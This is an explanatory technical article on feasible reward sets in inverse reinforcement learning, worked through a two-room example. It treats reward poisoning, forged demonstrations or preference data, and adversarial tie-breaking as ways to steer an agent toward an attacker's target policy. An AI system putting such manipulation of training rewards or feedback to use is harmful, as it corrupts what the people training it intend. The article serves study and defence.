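# Feasible Rewards in Inverse Reinforcement Learning and the Limits They Set on an Adversary

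## The problem, the terms and a two-room example

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) means inferring a reward function from observed behaviour. A reward function assigns a number to each action in each situation, and an agent that tries to collect as much reward as possible over time has a goal in that thin sense. Ordinary reinforcement learning solves the reverse problem, searching for good behaviour given a reward function. IRL seldom arrives at a single answer. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) characterised all the rewards under which a given way of behaving is optimal. They found a great many, a problem they called degeneracy, and proposed heuristics for picking one. More recent theory keeps the whole collection, called the feasible reward set.

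The same set describes what an attacker can do. Suppose an attacker can alter the reward of an agent that maximises whatever reward it receives, and wants it to behave in a particular way. The alteration works only if the new reward makes that behaviour optimal, which means the reward is in the behaviour's feasible set. Zhang and Parkes (2008), in *Value-Based Policy Teaching with Active Indirect Elicitation*, set the problem up this way for mostly benign cases, such as a teacher with gold stars or a firm with discounts. They add an incentive Δ to the agent's own reward R, and Δ can bring about a behaviour only if R + Δ is among the rewards that make it optimal. The observer usually looks at the feasible set of the agent's current behaviour, and the attacker at the feasible set of the behaviour it wants. A large feasible set makes it harder for an observer to identify the agent's reward,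 but gives an attacker more rewards to aim for.

### States, policies and values

Inverse reinforcement learning usually models the environment as a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of states, actions, transition probabilities, rewards and either a discount factor or a fixed horizon. At each step, the agent takes an action a in its current state s, collects the reward r(s, a) and moves to a next state with probabilities that depend only on s and a. A policy π gives the action, or the probability of each action, in every state.

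The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less, so a reward of 1 that arrives t steps from now is worth γ^t today. The value of a state under a policy, V(s), is the expected discounted total reward that the agent collects if it starts in s and follows the policy. The action value, Q(s, a), is the same total when the agent takes action a first and follows the policy from then on. The advantage of a in s is the difference, Q(s, a) − V(s). If it is positive, the agent would increase its expected total by taking a once in s and then following the policy, so the policy is not optimal.

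A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher value. It might seem that one policy could be best from one state and another policy from the next, but Chi, Chen and Wei (2025), in *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, recall the standard result that some deterministic policy is best from every state at once. Its values carry a star, and they satisfy the Bellman equation:

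$$Q^*(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V^*(s')]$$

Here s′ is the next state, E is the average over possible next states, weighted by their transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a), and V\*(s′) is the action value of the best action in s′.

In words, an action is worth its immediate reward plus the discounted worth of the best that can follow.

One more quantity makes the later mathematics much easier. The occupancy measure of a policy is the discounted share of time the policy spends on each state-action pair:

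$$d(s,a) = (1-\gamma) \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \Pr(s_t = s,\ a_t = a)$$

The factor 1 − γ makes the shares add up to 1. The sum of each share times the reward for its pair equals (1 − γ) times the policy's value from the starting state. We can therefore compare policies by comparing these weighted sums, which are linear in the reward for a fixed environment. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, base their whole treatment of feasible rewards on this fact.

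Some papers add up rewards over a fixed number of steps, and others use the long-run average reward per step, instead of discounting. The idea of a feasible set still applies, but numerical costs and margins from one convention do not transfer directly to another.

### Two rooms

An agent lives in two rooms, A and B. In either room it can stay or move to the other, and both actions always succeed. The discount factor is 0.5. Rewards appear throughout in the order (A-stay, A-move, B-stay, B-move). The true reward is (0, 0, 1, 0), so the agent earns 1 for each step it stays in B and 0 otherwise.

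The values take two lines. Staying in B forever earns 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + …, so V\*(B) = 2. From A the best plan is to move at once, which earns nothing now and reaches B one step later, so V\*(A) = 0 + 0.5 × 2 = 1. The action values follow from the Bellman equation:

- A-stay: 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5
- A-move: 0 + 0.5 × 2 = 1
- B-stay: 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2
- B-move: 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5

Value iteration can find the best plan without an initial guess at it. It starts with zeros everywhere and applies the Bellman equation repeatedly. In this example, the first three rounds give (0, 0, 1, 0), then (0, 0.5, 1.5, 0), then (0.25, 0.75, 1.75, 0.25). Chi and colleagues state the general result that the bound on the largest error is multiplied by γ each round.

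The expert is an agent that acts optimally, which in this example means moving from A and staying in B. The target policy is the policy an attacker wants the agent to adopt, which here is to stay in both rooms.

| Pair | Reward | Optimal action value | Advantage against the expert's policy | Expert's occupancy, starting in A | Target policy's occupancy, starting in A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-stay | 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 1 |
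| A-move | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| B-stay | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| B-move | 0 | 0.5 | −1.5 | 0 | 0 |

The expert's policy is optimal because no advantage in the fourth column is positive. *Inverse Concave-Utility Reinforcement Learning is Inverse Game Theory* (2024) defines the feasible reward set as the rewards that meet this condition.

The last column can mislead, because an agent that starts in A and follows the target policy never sees B, so what it would do in B doesn't affect its value from A. Under the reward (1, 0, 0, 0), an agent that starts in A stays there forever, as the target policy does, but one that starts in B leaves, because moving is worth 0.5 × 2 = 1 and staying is worth 0. Authors differ on whether this counts as success. Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2025), in *Reward Compatibility*, require only that a policy be optimal from the starting distribution, and they note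 that earlier definitions were stricter. The two-room example uses the strict reading, which requires a policy to be optimal from both A and B.

### Many rewards for one behaviour

An observer who watches the expert and knows the rooms, but not the reward, cannot recover (0, 0, 1, 0). The reward (0, 1, 1, 0), which also gives the agent 1 for leaving A, fits the same behavior. Both rooms are then worth 2. In each, the expert's action is worth 2 and the alternative is worth 1, so the expert's policy is still the only optimal one. Subtracting 1 from every entry gives (−1, 0, 0, −1), which also fits, although it only penalizes the agent for staying in A or leaving B and never gives it a positive reward. Watching longer would not help, because agents with any of these three rewards act the same way in both rooms. Lazzati and colleagues call the members of the feasible set "equally-plausible candidates"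 for the true reward.

If every entry of a candidate reward is the same number, every policy is optimal, including the expert's. Kim and colleagues list constant rewards among the degenerate members of the set because they cannot distinguish the expert's behaviour from any other.

Under the true reward, the target policy is worth 0 in A, while departing from it once, by moving to B and then staying there, is worth 0.5 × 2 = 1. The advantage of A-move is therefore +1, and the true reward lies outside the target policy's feasible set, so the attacker has to change the reward. Raising the reward for staying in A to 1 gives (1, 0, 1, 0). Staying is then worth 2 in either room and moving is worth 1, so the agent stays. Smaller changes would also work.

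A constant reward is also in the target policy's feasible set, but it makes all policies tie, so an attacker who installed it could not predict what the agent would do. The attacker's reward must be in the feasible set, but that alone does not guarantee that the agent will follow the target policy. Zhang and Parkes rule out ties by requiring the desired action to beat every other action by at least a small positive amount, called the margin. A policy is inducible if some reward permitted to the attacker makes it strictly better than every other policy. The definition is restricted to permitted rewards because real attackers face limits on which rewards they can change and by how much.

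### Three adversaries

The adversary with the most direct access alters rewards while the agent trains, which is called reward poisoning. Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues (2020), in *Policy Teaching via Environment Poisoning*, suppose an attacker who knows the true reward and the transition probabilities, does not know the agent's learning algorithm, and wants to keep the changes small enough to escape notice. The attacker may rewrite the reward function before the agent plans, or intercept rewards one at a time as the agent learns. Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Poison Rewards?*, study an intercepting attacker who sees the state, the action and the true reward at every step, then passes the learner a reward of the attacker's choosing. They measure the attack by the sum of the absolute differences between the true and altered rewards. Their practical case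 is training on an untrusted simulator. An attacker may aim for a full target policy, but *Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* (2020) also mentions steering the agent into or away from certain states, and allows a target that accepts several actions in a state. An attacker who only wanted to keep the agent in A could leave the action in B unspecified.

Another adversary supplies the evidence from which someone else infers a reward, without altering any reward itself. The evidence may be demonstrations or preferences (judgments about which of two behaviours is better). Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues observe that many modern reward signals come from human feedback or interaction data, and that such data may be "strategically manipulated". In the two rooms, a false demonstrator stays wherever it is. An observer who mistakes it for an expert will compute the target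 policy's feasible set and train the agent on a reward from that set. The forger therefore controls the set, but the observer chooses the reward within it and might pick a useless constant one. A careful observer would probably avoid that by following Ng and Russell's advice to prefer rewards that separate the observed policy as widely as possible from its rivals. This advice is sensible when the data are honest, but when they are forged it leads the observer to choose a reward that strongly favours the forger's target policy.

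The remaining adversary changes neither the training rewards nor the data, but chooses freely among the rewards that fit honest behaviour. Kim and colleagues note that the feasible reward a solver returns may depend on its objective or its tie-breaking rule, so whoever sets that rule has this power. If the behaviour is exactly optimal and the agent will act in the same environment, this adversary can at most make the target policy tie with the expert's, because every feasible reward makes the expert's policy optimal.

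Two things loosen that constraint, and one is a change in the agent's circumstances. The reward (0, 2.5, 1, 0) fits the expert perfectly at a discount of 0.5. If the discount rises to 0.9, an agent with this reward shuttles between the rooms, because leaving B to collect 2.5 again is worth 10.35 and staying is worth 10. An agent with the true reward would still settle in B.

The other is tolerance for mistakes. Kim and colleagues work with imperfect demonstrators, and keep every reward under which each demonstrator falls short of the best policy by no more than a declared amount. They measure the shortfall with occupancy shares, and scale rewards to be non-negative and sum to 1. Suppose the observer in the two-room example allows a shortfall of 0.1 for an agent that starts in A. The reward (0.4, 0.3, 0.3, 0) then survives, because the expert scores 0.3 under it and staying in A scores 0.4.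 The target policy is also strictly optimal in both rooms under this reward, so an adversary who may choose among the surviving rewards can now get everything the attacker wanted. Kim and colleagues bound the largest shortfall of the truly optimal policy under any surviving reward. That shortfall is only 0.1 here, but the agent's score under the true reward, on the same scale, falls from 0.5 to 0.

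### What the agent optimises

That gap between 0.1 and 0.5 comes from measuring with two different rewards, which are easy to confuse because "optimise" can refer either to the reward the agent receives or to how good its behaviour is by some other standard. An agent in room A with the poisoned reward (1, 0, 1, 0) optimises the reward it receives perfectly and collects a value of 2. Under the true reward, its behaviour is worth 0, while the expert's would be worth 1. Similarly, in *Defense Against Reward Poisoning Attacks in Reinforcement Learning* (2021), the undefended agent adopts the target policy because it maximises its score under the poisoned reward.

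The attacker may judge policies by a third reward function. Zhang and Parkes give the interested party its own reward function, which the agent never sees, and the party looks for the teachable policy that scores best on it. The word "optimal" therefore always needs a stated reward, which can be the received one, the true one or the attacker's.

The distinction also changes what counts as a successful attack. For an agent that plans with a poisoned model, Rakhsha and colleagues define success by the reward, requiring the target policy to outperform every other policy by a set margin under the poisoned reward. For an agent that is still learning, they define success by behaviour, because a learner may never settle on a fixed policy. The fraction of steps on which the learner's action differs from the target policy's must go to zero as training continues.

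The first kind of success implies the second only with an assumption about the agent. Zhang and Parkes explicitly assume that the agent can solve its planning problem and that it plans with its current reward, without reasoning about future incentives. A weak learner might receive (1, 0, 1, 0) and still wander between the rooms. An agent with a constant reward might stay in both rooms by chance, and an observer would see the target policy even though the reward gave the agent no reason to prefer it.

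## How to compute the rewards that fit observed behaviour

An observer who knows the expert's policy and the transition probabilities can compute the whole feasible set from a few linear equations and inequalities. There are three standard ways to describe the set, each derived from the one before. The first is a test of whether a given reward belongs to it, and the second is a formula that generates every reward in it. The third is the most geometric and suits linear programming, the usual method for optimising a linear quantity under linear constraints.

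### Testing a reward

Ng and Russell gave the test in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. Metelli, Ramponi and colleagues (2021), in *Provably Efficient Learning of Transferable Rewards*, restate it in terms of advantages. A reward is feasible exactly when the expert's policy meets two conditions:

- every action the expert takes has an advantage of zero;
- every action the expert never takes has an advantage of zero or less.

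If the expert is deterministic and every action it avoids has a strictly negative advantage, its policy is the only optimal one.

Running the test takes little work. With the policy fixed, the value of each state is a linear function of the rewards, so the observer solves one linear equation per state and then checks one inequality for each action the expert avoids. In the two rooms, let A-stay stand for the reward for staying in A, and so on. The expert stays in B forever, so V(B) = 2 × B-stay. From A it moves once and then stays, so V(A) = A-move + B-stay. Staying in A for one step before returning to the expert's policy is worth A-stay + ½V(A), which must not exceed V(A). Leaving B for one step is worth B-move + ½V(A), which must not exceed V(B). Substituting the values gives the expert's feasible set:

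$$\text{A-stay} \le \tfrac12(\text{A-move} + \text{B-stay}), \qquad \text{B-move} + \tfrac12\,\text{A-move} \le 1\tfrac12\,\text{B-stay}$$

The true reward (0, 0, 1, 0) passes, since 0 is below ½ and 0 is below 1½.

The same steps give the feasible set for the target policy of staying in both rooms. The conditions are A-stay ≥ ½(A-move + B-stay) and B-stay ≥ ½(A-stay + B-move). The first is the expert's first condition with the inequality reversed, so the two sets overlap only at rewards that make staying in A and leaving it equally good.

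The rooms allow four deterministic policies, and every reward makes at least one of them optimal. The four policies' feasible sets therefore cover all possible rewards and overlap only where policies tie. If every reward entry lies between 0 and 1, the expert's set fills 31/108 of the possible rewards by volume, or about 29%, so watching the expert in both rooms rules out roughly 71% of them. The target policy's set fills about 14%.

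An expert that randomises reveals more about its reward. If it sometimes stayed in A and sometimes left, both actions would need an advantage of zero, and the first inequality would become an equation. Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli (2023) point out in *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the constraints depend on which actions the expert ever plays, not on how often it plays them, because an optimal agent plays only optimal actions.

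### Generating every reward

The test turns into a formula by rearrangement. The advantage of an action is r(s, a) + γE[V(s′)] − V(s), where s′ is the next state. Call the advantage −ζ(s, a), so that ζ is a penalty of zero or more, and solve for the reward:

$$r(s,a) = V(s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s')] - \zeta(s,a)$$

The penalty is zero on every action the expert takes. Metelli and colleagues proved in 2021 that a reward is feasible if and only if it has this form for some function V and some penalties. The observer may choose any real numbers for the values of V and any penalties of zero or more for the other actions.

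Half of that claim is the rearrangement just made. For the other half, suppose someone picks V and ζ freely and builds a reward from them. Let an agent follow any policy from a state s₀. Its expected discounted total contains V(s₀) − γV(s₁), then γV(s₁) − γ²V(s₂), and so on, so every term cancels except V(s₀). What remains is

$$V^{\pi}(s_0) = V(s_0) - \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \zeta(s_t,a_t)\Big]$$

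The expert never incurs a penalty, so its value is exactly V(s₀), and every other policy has a value of at most V(s₀). This also explains why testing single departures is enough. A policy that departs from the expert's many times incurs many penalties, and nothing later offsets them.

With V = (1, 2) and penalties of ½ for staying in A and 1½ for leaving B, the formula returns the true reward for the two rooms.

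| Pair | V(s) − ½V(s′) | Penalty | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-stay | 1 − ½ = ½ | ½ | 0 |
| A-move | 1 − 1 = 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B-stay | 2 − 1 = 1 | 0 | 1 |
| B-move | 2 − ½ = 1½ | 1½ | 0 |

The formula should have a minus sign before the next-state value. *Active Exploration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Lindner, Krause and Ramponi, 2022) adapts the formula to a fixed horizon, but at least one circulating copy has a plus sign before that value. Metelli and colleagues (2023) give the same lemma with the correct minus sign. With a plus sign, choosing V = (1, 0) and no penalties would produce the reward (1.5, 1, 0, 0.5). That reward is not feasible, because the expert moves from A for a value of 1 when staying one step longer is worth 2.

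A deterministic expert leaves one value free per state and one penalty free per avoided action, which together make as many free numbers as the reward has entries. The feasible set is therefore a solid region of reward space, not a thin surface within it. Changing V shifts the worth of all the actions in a state by the same amount. This is known as potential shaping, and it never alters the optimal policies. Changing ζ alters how bad the avoided actions are. Metelli and colleagues observe that seeing an expert take an action reveals only that the action is optimal, not how far the others fall short.

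### A corner of a polytope

The cancellation argument compares the expert with every other policy, and occupancy measures let us express that comparison geometrically. A policy's score is r·d, the sum of its occupancy shares d, each multiplied by the corresponding reward in r. A reward r is feasible when the expert's score, r·d_E, is at least as high as r·d for any other possible shares d.

Not every list of shares is possible. The time an agent spends in a state must equal what the starting distribution μ₀ puts there plus what flows in from other steps:

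$$\sum_a d(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\,\mu_0(s) + \gamma \sum_{s',a'} P(s \mid s',a')\, d(s',a'), \qquad d \ge 0$$

These linear conditions enclose a region with flat sides and sharp corners, called a polytope. Its corners are the occupancy measures of deterministic policies. For an agent that starts in A, the polytope is a triangle:

- (1, 0, 0, 0), for either policy that stays in A;
- (0, ½, ½, 0), for the expert;
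- (0, ⅔, 0, ⅓), for the policy that always moves.

A linear score over a triangle reaches its maximum at a corner, so the expert only has to score at least as high as the other two corners. The comparison with staying in A requires ½(A-move + B-stay) ≥ A-stay. The comparison with always moving requires ½(A-move + B-stay) ≥ ⅔ A-move + ⅓ B-move, which simplifies to B-move + ½ A-move ≤ 1½ B-stay. The advantage test produced the same two inequalities.

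A set of this shape is called a normal cone. If we picture a reward as an arrow, the normal cone at a corner holds every arrow along which that corner is the furthest point of the polytope. It is a cone because multiplying a feasible reward by a positive number, or adding two feasible rewards, gives another feasible reward. The feasible set of Kim and colleagues is the part of this cone where the reward's entries are non-negative and sum to 1.

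The geometric version agrees with the advantage test only if the expert's path visits every state. When the expert starts in B, the reward (1, 0, 1, 0) belongs to the expert's normal cone but fails the advantage test, because an agent placed in A would stay there. The two definitions agree if every state has a nonzero probability of being the start state.

Kim and colleagues also write the set in a form that a solver can use directly. A reward r is feasible if some function v satisfies

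$$v(s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[v(s')] \ge r(s,a) \ \text{ for every } s,a, \qquad (1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}_{\mu_0}[v(s_0)] = r \cdot d_E$$

This restates the formula with values and penalties. The slack in each inequality is the penalty ζ, and the equation makes ζ zero wherever the expert spends time. For the true reward and a start in A, v = (1, 2) works, because ½ × 1 equals the expert's score of ½.

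Since the constraints are linear in r and v, an observer can use a solver to find the largest or smallest value of any entry across the whole feasible set. With Kim and colleagues' scale and a start in A, staying in B must carry at least ⅙ of the total reward, and staying in A can carry at most ⅓. The reward for leaving A may lie anywhere from 0 to ¾, so the observer learns little about it, although the expert takes that action whenever it is in A.

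### Rewards that explain everything

Every feasible set contains the constant rewards, under which all policies are equally good. The formula gives these rewards when every penalty is zero and V is the same in both rooms. Setting V to 0 gives a reward of 0 everywhere, and setting it to 2 gives a reward of 1 everywhere.

Any choice of V without penalties has the same defect, so excluding the constants would not be enough. With V = (1, 2) and no penalties, the formula gives (0.5, 0, 1, 1.5). By the cancellation argument, every policy then earns exactly 1 from A and 2 from B, so an agent with this reward has no reason to choose one action over another, even though the reward appears to favour being in B and, still more, leaving it.

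The observer can exclude the zero reward, the constants and the disguised versions, which all have zero penalties, by keeping only rewards whose penalties on avoided actions are at least some margin β > 0. In the two rooms, this lowers the right-hand side of each inequality by β. The true reward still qualifies for any β up to ½, its smaller penalty.

A margin means little unless the scale of the rewards is fixed, because multiplying a reward by ten multiplies its penalties by ten. Even on a fixed scale, a required margin can be too large for any reward to meet. If the entries must lie between −1 and 1, the largest possible margin in the two rooms is 2, and only (−1, 1, 1, −1) achieves it. In 2023 Metelli and colleagues gave an example in which a small change in the transition probabilities makes an achievable margin unattainable, provided the horizon is long enough.

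Ng and Russell handled the problem by choosing an objective that favours large margins. Komanduru and Honorio (2019), in *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate their linear program for rewards that depend only on the state. It adds up, over all states, the gap between the expert's action and its best rival, then subtracts λ times the sum of the absolute rewards, where λ is a weight that favours simple rewards. With state rewards R_A and R_B, both of the expert's conditions reduce to R_B ≥ R_A, and the quantity to maximise is

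$$2(R_B - R_A) - \lambda(|R_A| + |R_B|)$$

If rewards must lie between −1 and 1, any λ below 2 gives R_A = −1 and R_B = 1. Any λ above 2 makes both rewards zero, the degenerate answer the objective was supposed to avoid, so the heuristic depends on a sensible choice of λ.

Komanduru and Honorio instead impose a gap of at least 1 at every state and minimise the sum of the absolute rewards. A reward of zero everywhere cannot satisfy that constraint, so the choice of λ no longer matters. The solution still need not be unique. In the two rooms, (0, 1), (−1, 0) and every weighted average of the two are all solutions.

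### Rival policies and permitted rewards

Each inequality that defines the normal cone requires the observed policy to do at least as well as one alternative policy. So far the alternatives have included all policies, but a real agent may have fewer options. A reward is feasible relative to a policy class if, under that reward, the observed policy does at least as well as every other policy in the class. Removing policies from the class removes inequalities, so the feasible set grows or stays the same.

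Suppose the agent in the two rooms cannot leave B. The inequality for B-move no longer applies, and the reward (0, 0, 1, 5) now fits the expert's behaviour. An agent that could leave B would do so under that reward, so an observer who is wrong about the agent's abilities will reject a reward that fits or keep one that doesn't.

Which policy is best under a given reward can also depend on the policy class. An agent that cannot tell the rooms apart must use the same action probabilities in both. If it is equally likely to start in either room, it always has an even chance of being in B, whatever it does, and it earns 1 there only when it stays. Always staying is therefore its best policy under the true reward. The true reward is in the target policy's feasible set relative to this class, so an attacker would not need to change it, although it is outside the feasible set relative to all policies.

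The advantage test fails in that example because leaving A has an advantage of +1 under the target policy, but the agent cannot leave A without also leaving B. An observer who ran the test on such an agent would wrongly rule out its actual reward, (0, 0, 1, 0). When a one-step departure lies outside the class, only the direct comparison of scores gives the right answer.

If the observer considers only a narrower class of rewards, the feasible set shrinks to the part that lies in that class. The 2023 paper by Metelli and colleagues lists several common restrictions, such as requiring that the reward depend only on the state or, for problems with a fixed horizon, that it stay the same at every step.

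The state-only restriction reduces the expert's feasible set in the two rooms to the single condition R_B ≥ R_A, but it also excludes the true reward, which is 1 for staying in B and 0 for leaving it. An observer could at best recover something like (0, 0, 1, 1), which rewards being in B whatever the agent does next. The expert behaves identically under both rewards, so the observer could never detect the mistake from its behaviour.

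If the permitted rewards depend only on the state, no reward can make an agent strictly prefer the target policy of staying in whichever room it is in. Staying in A is optimal only if R_A ≥ R_B, and staying in B is optimal only if R_B ≥ R_A, so the two rewards must be equal, and then every policy is equally good. Without the restriction, it is easy to make any deterministic policy strictly optimal, for example by setting V to zero and penalising every action the policy doesn't choose by 1.

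Komanduru and Honorio give a geometric criterion for telling these situations apart. They write each optimality condition as F·R ≥ 0, where F is a point computed from the transition probabilities and the discount factor. A reward that makes the policy strictly optimal exists exactly when the origin lies outside the convex hull of these points, the smallest convex shape containing them all. The expert's two conditions give the same point, (−1, 1), so such a reward exists. The target policy's conditions give (2, −2) and (−2, 2), with the origin halfway between them, so that policy can at best tie with others.

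Both sets of transition probabilities sum to 1, so the entries of every F sum to zero, and a constant non-zero reward always satisfies every condition with equality. This rules out a regime that Komanduru and Honorio also describe, in which the origin is in the interior of the hull and no non-zero reward makes the policy optimal. Their criterion for strict optimality is unaffected.

### Experts that fall short

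People make mistakes, so an observer who assumes perfectly optimal behaviour may exclude the true reward. For a single expert, Lazzati and colleagues define a feasible set containing every reward under which the best possible value exceeds the expert's value by at least L and at most U, where both bounds are known. Setting both to zero gives the ordinary feasible set.

Suppose a demonstrator starts in A and stays there, and the observer knows that it loses between 0.5 and 1.5 of discounted value compared with the best plan. Staying is worth 2 × A-stay. The competing plans are to move and then stay in B, which is worth A-move + B-stay, and to keep moving, which is worth 4/3 A-move + 2/3 B-move. A reward fits if neither plan beats staying by more than 1.5 and at least one beats it by 0.5 or more. The true reward meets both conditions, with a loss of exactly 1.

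A lower limit L above zero excludes zero, constant and disguised rewards without any margin, because no policy falls short under them. But it also makes the set of acceptable rewards harder to compute. The upper limit is still a list of linear inequalities, whereas the lower limit is met if any one rival policy beats the demonstrator by at least L, so the average of two acceptable rewards may be unacceptable. For example, (0, 0, 0.5, 0) and (0, 0, −0.5, 0.75) each give the demonstrator a loss of 0.5, while their average, (0, 0, 0, 0.375), gives it a loss of only 0.25. A solver would have to consider each possible rival in turn. If L = 0, this problem disappears, and it is enough to replace the equation in Kim and colleagues' linear program with an inequality that allows the shortfall.

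Imperfect agents can also help when the observer sees an optimal expert. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts*, Poiani, Curti and colleagues (2024) study an observer who sees one optimal expert and several weaker agents. For each weaker agent, the observer knows an upper bound ξ on how much worse it performs than the expert from any state. Racing teams, for instance, employ professionals, test drivers and young drivers in training.

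In the formula with values and penalties, any policy's loss is its expected discounted sum of penalties, so each weaker agent adds the condition that its sum must not exceed ξ. This condition does not restrict the values V. It limits the penalties only on actions that the weaker agent takes and the expert avoids, and the limit is tighter for actions the weaker agent takes more often.

For deterministic agents and rewards between 0 and 1, Poiani and colleagues show that the penalty on such an action is at most ξ or 1/(1 − γ), whichever is smaller. Without the weaker agent, the limit is 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 at a discount of 0.99. A weaker agent that loses at most ξ = 5 cuts this limit on individual penalties by a factor of 20, but the feasible set as a whole need not shrink by the same factor.

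In the two rooms, let the weaker agent stay wherever it is. Under the true reward it loses 1 from A and nothing from B, so ξ = 1 is an honest bound. It pays the penalty for staying in A on every step, which adds up to twice the penalty, so that penalty can be at most ½. The simple cap would have allowed 1. The new condition on the reward is

$$\text{A-stay} \ge \tfrac12(\text{A-move} + \text{B-stay}) - \tfrac12$$

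This excludes (0, 1, 1, 0), which fits the expert's behaviour but would make the weaker agent lose 2. Adding the weaker agent removes roughly a fifth of the feasible set, reducing its share of rewards with entries between 0 and 1 from about 29% to about 23%. It does not further constrain the penalty for leaving B, because the weaker agent never leaves B.

Observing a worse agent may not narrow the set of feasible rewards. An agent that always moves loses 2 when starting from B under the true reward, so a valid ξ must be at least 2. That equals 1/(1 − γ), the largest loss possible when rewards lie between 0 and 1, so the condition excludes no reward. Poiani and colleagues note that an agent identical to the expert doesn't narrow the set either, since it never takes an action the expert avoids. The set shrinks most when a weaker agent behaves very differently from the expert but does almost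 as well.

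## How to estimate those rewards from limited data

The calculations so far assumed that the observer knows the expert's policy and the transition probabilities. In practice, the observer has to infer both from records of what the expert did and where actions led. Errors in the inferred transitions usually move the boundary of the estimated feasible set only a little, but errors in the inferred policy can produce a very different set.

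Suppose faulty records lead the observer to believe that an attempt to leave A succeeds only 80% of the time and that the agent otherwise remains in A. If leaving A earns 0 and staying in B earns 1, the highest feasible reward for staying in A falls from 0.5 to 0.44, and the highest for leaving B rises from 1.5 to 1.56. The estimated set therefore excludes some rewards that fit the expert's behavior and includes some that don't.

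If the observer has the transitions right but thinks the expert stays in A, it computes the target policy's feasible set instead of the expert's. If it thinks the expert sometimes stays in A and sometimes leaves, the set shrinks to a thin surface. When the observer knows that the expert is deterministic, one observation in each state is enough to prevent these errors. They are harder to prevent when the expert may randomise, because an action it takes once in a thousand visits can easily go unseen for hundreds of visits.

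### The distance between two sets

To measure these errors, Metelli and colleagues (2023) use the Hausdorff distance. For every reward in one set, find the closest reward in the other and note the gap between them. Do the same in the opposite direction. The distance is the largest gap found:

$$\mathcal{H}(R,\hat R)=\max\Big\{\sup_{r\in R}\inf_{\hat r\in \hat R} d(r,\hat r),\ \sup_{\hat r\in \hat R}\inf_{r\in R} d(r,\hat r)\Big\}$$

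Here R is the true set, R̂ is the estimate, and d is the largest difference between two rewards in any single entry. Lindner and colleagues use a similar criterion and compare its two directions to "recall" (the estimate misses no true candidate) and "precision" (the estimate contains nothing far from a true candidate).

With reward entries between 0 and 1, the mistake about the door out of A puts the estimated set about 0.04 from the true one, while the mistake about the policy puts it 0.5 away. For instance, the reward (0, 1, 1, 0) fits the expert, and the nearest reward that fits the target policy is (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0). Two feasible sets can't be more than 0.5 apart, because each contains the constant reward of 0.5 and every possible reward lies within 0.5 of that.

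An estimate of a single reward depends on both sampling error and the observer's tie-breaking rule. Two observers with perfect data could return (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0) without either making a mistake. The set of feasible rewards is unique, so more data can bring an estimate closer to it. A guarantee for the whole set also applies even if an adversary later picks the reward.

Metelli and colleagues prove that the distance is at most 2ρ/(1 + ρ) for problems with a fixed number of steps and rewards between −1 and 1. For each state, action and step, they sum the absolute differences between the true and estimated next-state probabilities, add 1 if the observer is wrong about whether the expert ever takes that action, and multiply the total by the number of steps left, counting the current one. The largest result is ρ. For example, if the largest result comes from a total probability error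 of 0.02 with ten steps left, ρ is 0.2 and the sets are at most ⅓ apart. A single mistake about the expert's actions makes ρ at least 1. The bound is then uninformative, because all feasible sets contain the zero reward and so lie within 1 of each other anyway.

The bound fails if the observer admits only rewards that depend on the state alone. In an example from the same paper, the expert's action leads to a good state slightly more than half the time, and the alternative leads there exactly half the time. If the observer estimates the expert's chance at slightly below half, the estimated set contains only rewards that make the good state worth no more than the bad one. The true and estimated sets are then at least 1 apart, however small the error in the probability. Metelli and colleagues caution that this limits recovery of the restricted set by estimating transitions, and doesn't show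 that state-only rewards are unlearnable in general.

### How many samples the observer needs

Metelli and colleagues also gave a lower bound on the number of samples. A sample here is one query to a generative model, which lets the observer pick any state, action and step and see where the action leads. For any algorithm that meets the accuracy requirement on every problem, there is some problem on which it needs, on average, at least this many:

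$$\Omega\!\left(\frac{H^3 S A}{\varepsilon^2}\Big(\log\frac{1}{\delta}+S\Big)\right)$$

- S is the number of states and A the number of actions.
- H is the number of steps in an episode.
- ε is the largest Hausdorff distance the observer will accept.
- δ is the largest acceptable probability of missing that accuracy.
- Ω means "at least a constant times", so the formula gives rates of growth and not actual counts.

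The result assumes that the observer already knows the expert's policy, so all the samples go towards learning the transitions. It applies when ε is at most 1/64, δ is at most 1/32, and the problem has at least 9 states, 2 actions and 12 steps. If the transition probabilities are the same at every step, H³ becomes H².

The S in the brackets comes from a problem in which each of the expert's alternatives makes half of the possible next states slightly more likely and the other half slightly less likely. Some feasible rewards depend on that pattern, so the observer has to learn it, and the number of possible patterns grows exponentially with S. Halving ε quadruples the number of queries required. Doubling S also roughly quadruples it once S is much larger than log(1/δ). Querying every state, action and step equally often matches the bound up to logarithmic factors, so choosing queries more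 cleverly cannot help much in the worst case.

Few real observers can query any state they like. Lindner and colleagues' algorithm, AceIRL, must reach a state by acting in the environment before it can learn anything there. It keeps an upper bound on the reward error for every state, action and step. The simplest version plans a policy as if that bound were the reward, which leads it to explore where the reward is most uncertain. The full version also predicts how much a policy will reduce the error, and concentrates on policies that might still be optimal. In the worst case it needs on the order of H⁵R²SA/ε² samples, where R is the largest possible reward, but it can need fewer when the best action in each state is clearly better than the rest.

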